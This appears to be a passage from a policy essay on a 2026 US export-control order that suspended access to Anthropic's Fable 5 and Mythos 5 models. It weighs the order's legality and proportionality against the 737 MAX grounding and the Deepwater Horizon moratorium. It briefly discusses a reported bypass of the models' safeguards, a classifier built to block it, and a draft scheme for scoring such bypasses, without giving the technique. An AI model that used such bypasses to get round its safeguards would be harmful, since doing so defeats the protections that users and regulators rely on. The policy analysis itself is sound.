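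A hurried check would not have been good enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million foreign nationals use a model and a new check wrongly clears one in a thousand. Then 100,000 people would have access without the required license.

Checking the account holder doesn't show who is using the model, either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people also reach models through their employers' internal tools and through autonomous agents. If the treasury agent had run on Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every employee who could send the agent a request, as well as who owned the company.

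The dependable method is to start with no users and add them one organization at a time, which is slow. The first approved list came two weeks later. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for some American organizations it had already vetted, so the lack of notice probably did as much as the wording to make the suspension total.

Anthropic's older models stayed online, so an agent that could fall back on one of them would have kept working that night, though with somewhat different judgment. An agent that could only call Fable 5 would have stopped making decisions that Friday evening while its loans were still open.

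### What the government disclosed

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics and that the government had described the problem only verbally. Officials did not publish the order, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that even the full text does not explain which military uses the models made possible.

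*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and a fuller defense of the controls by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a grave failure of the safeguards, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the controls were a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and reported that all eight could reproduce the most serious result.

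If Anthropic is right, taking Fable 5 offline denied foreign spies very little, and the order fails the second requirement of proportionality, that a measure be able to achieve its aim. But Anthropic itself ran the tests behind that claim. Officials may also have worried more about what a determined state could find next than about what Amazon had found. That worry would be reasonable, but outsiders can't weigh it because the government has not released its assessment.

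Anthropic complied. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those standards. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a similar power with protection against political favoritism.

There was some reason to worry about favoritism. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier that year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cybersecurity abilities. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. That may well be true, but nobody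 outside the government could check it without a published threshold.

### The return

Access came back in stages, and the model with fewer safeguards came back first.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

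The order makes sense if the worry was about who was using the models, since the government could check a list of organizations name by name but not the public. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of the approved organizations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

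Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

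After that, no license was needed, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its remaining partners, including foreign ones, could regain access to Mythos 5.

### Judging the order as an emergency power

The order was narrow in that it named only two models, both from one company. But it affected everyone who used them, a group Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people.

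One cabinet secretary had the power to issue the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order or had to. An ordinary export license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so letting one foreign customer use Mythos 5 would have required more review than cutting off access worldwide.

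The secretary's authority to do this is also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and no one had used it before to require a license for every foreigner everywhere. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that authority.

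The department could answer that access does give away the technology, because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's essay questions this because the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

The legal trigger was an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. In conversation, officials put at least as much weight on Anthropic's manner. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes another source suggesting that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix". A company's refusal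 to act does matter, because it leaves a regulator with only harsher measures, but a company's manner is not a reliable guide to whether its product is safe.

The first letter set no end date, and Anthropic and the government negotiated the conditions for lifting the ban over two and a half weeks. The conditions went well beyond the bypass that had started the dispute and covered models Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly existing practice and partly its own proposals, so the government may not have forced them on the company. Still, an official who can suspend a product without stating the conditions for restoring it has leverage to seek other concessions.

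Other companies noticed the suspension. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. In his executive order of 2 June, the president had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, and had expressly declined to authorize compulsory licensing. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that route, a threat that makes the scheme much less voluntary.

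Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile. The written rules do not yet reflect that approach. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an export rule that took effect in November covers remote access to advanced chips but deletes an unenforced control on model weights.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

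American regulators have stopped a dangerous technology on limited evidence before, with better conditions for restarting it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. On 12 March, two days after the second crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China and the European Union had already grounded it. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage showed similarities between the two flights.

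Investigators had not yet established a cause, and the FAA did not claim one in its order. The order prohibited flights with no end date, though owners could get permits to move empty aircraft into storage.

The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months, and published what each aircraft needed before it could carry passengers again. The main requirement was new software for the system that had forced the noses of both aircraft down in response to a single faulty sensor. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight, and pilots needed new training. The FAA had published the proposed repairs for public comment that August.

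A regulator can act on weak evidence if it demands strong evidence before the restart. Specific restart conditions also restrain both the regulator and the company. Boeing could not get the aircraft flying again by argument alone, and once an airline had done the listed work on an aircraft, the FAA had little excuse for keeping it grounded. Such conditions don't keep a suspension short, however. Waiting for better evidence before grounding the fleet would have been a mistake, because the FAA had already waited too long. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on one.

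The two cases differ in what counts as a repair. Boeing could correct the faulty software and show that the same failure would not recur. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to people who try to get around its safeguards, so a ban that lasted until Fable 5 was "fixed" would probably never end. The condition for lifting a ban has to be a tolerable level of risk.

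Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft method for scoring bypasses. The score would depend on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. This is a sensible start, but these companies sell the models or access to them, so somebody else should decide which scores justify imposing or lifting a suspension.

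A grounded airliner is also safe while it is parked, but the treasury agent's loans would continue while its model was suspended. A suspension as long as Boeing's 20-month grounding would therefore be ruinous.

### The drilling moratorium in court

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. At the end of May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued on 7 June.

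Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June. He found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure meant all the others were dangerous, and asked whether all airplanes are a danger because one was. The department had also published a safety report that wrongly implied outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium.

Salazar issued a new moratorium on 12 July. It had a longer justification, an end date of 30 November, and a definition based on the rigs' safety equipment instead of the depth of the water, but it covered mostly the same rigs. Feldman held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had forbidden only the first moratorium. Salazar lifted the second moratorium early, in October 2010, for companies that met new safety rules, but regulators did not approve the first new well of the kind it had covered until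 the end of February 2011.

The lawsuit made the government give better reasons but hardly changed what it did. Conditions for restarting are of limited use to a company if the office that has to confirm they have been met is slow.

A court would have found it harder to do even this much for Fable 5. Feldman took 15 days to rule. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued over the export order on 23 June. At Feldman's pace, a judge would have ruled on 8 July, a week after the models returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that Legion dropped its case once it had access again. That left the legal questions unanswered. American courts can sometimes rule on a short-lived order that is likely to recur, but only if someone continues to pursue the case.

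The law was also less favorable to Legion. Feldman applied the general statute that lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control act from that statute, so Legion had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. Proving either is much harder than showing that an official explained himself badly.

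Anthropic negotiated and left the lawsuit to a customer. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. A company in that position may accept an order it believes is unlawful. The treasury agent's depositors might be more willing to challenge an order, but they would have to know about it first. Export letters of this kind are confidential, and this one would have gone to the supplier of the agent's model.
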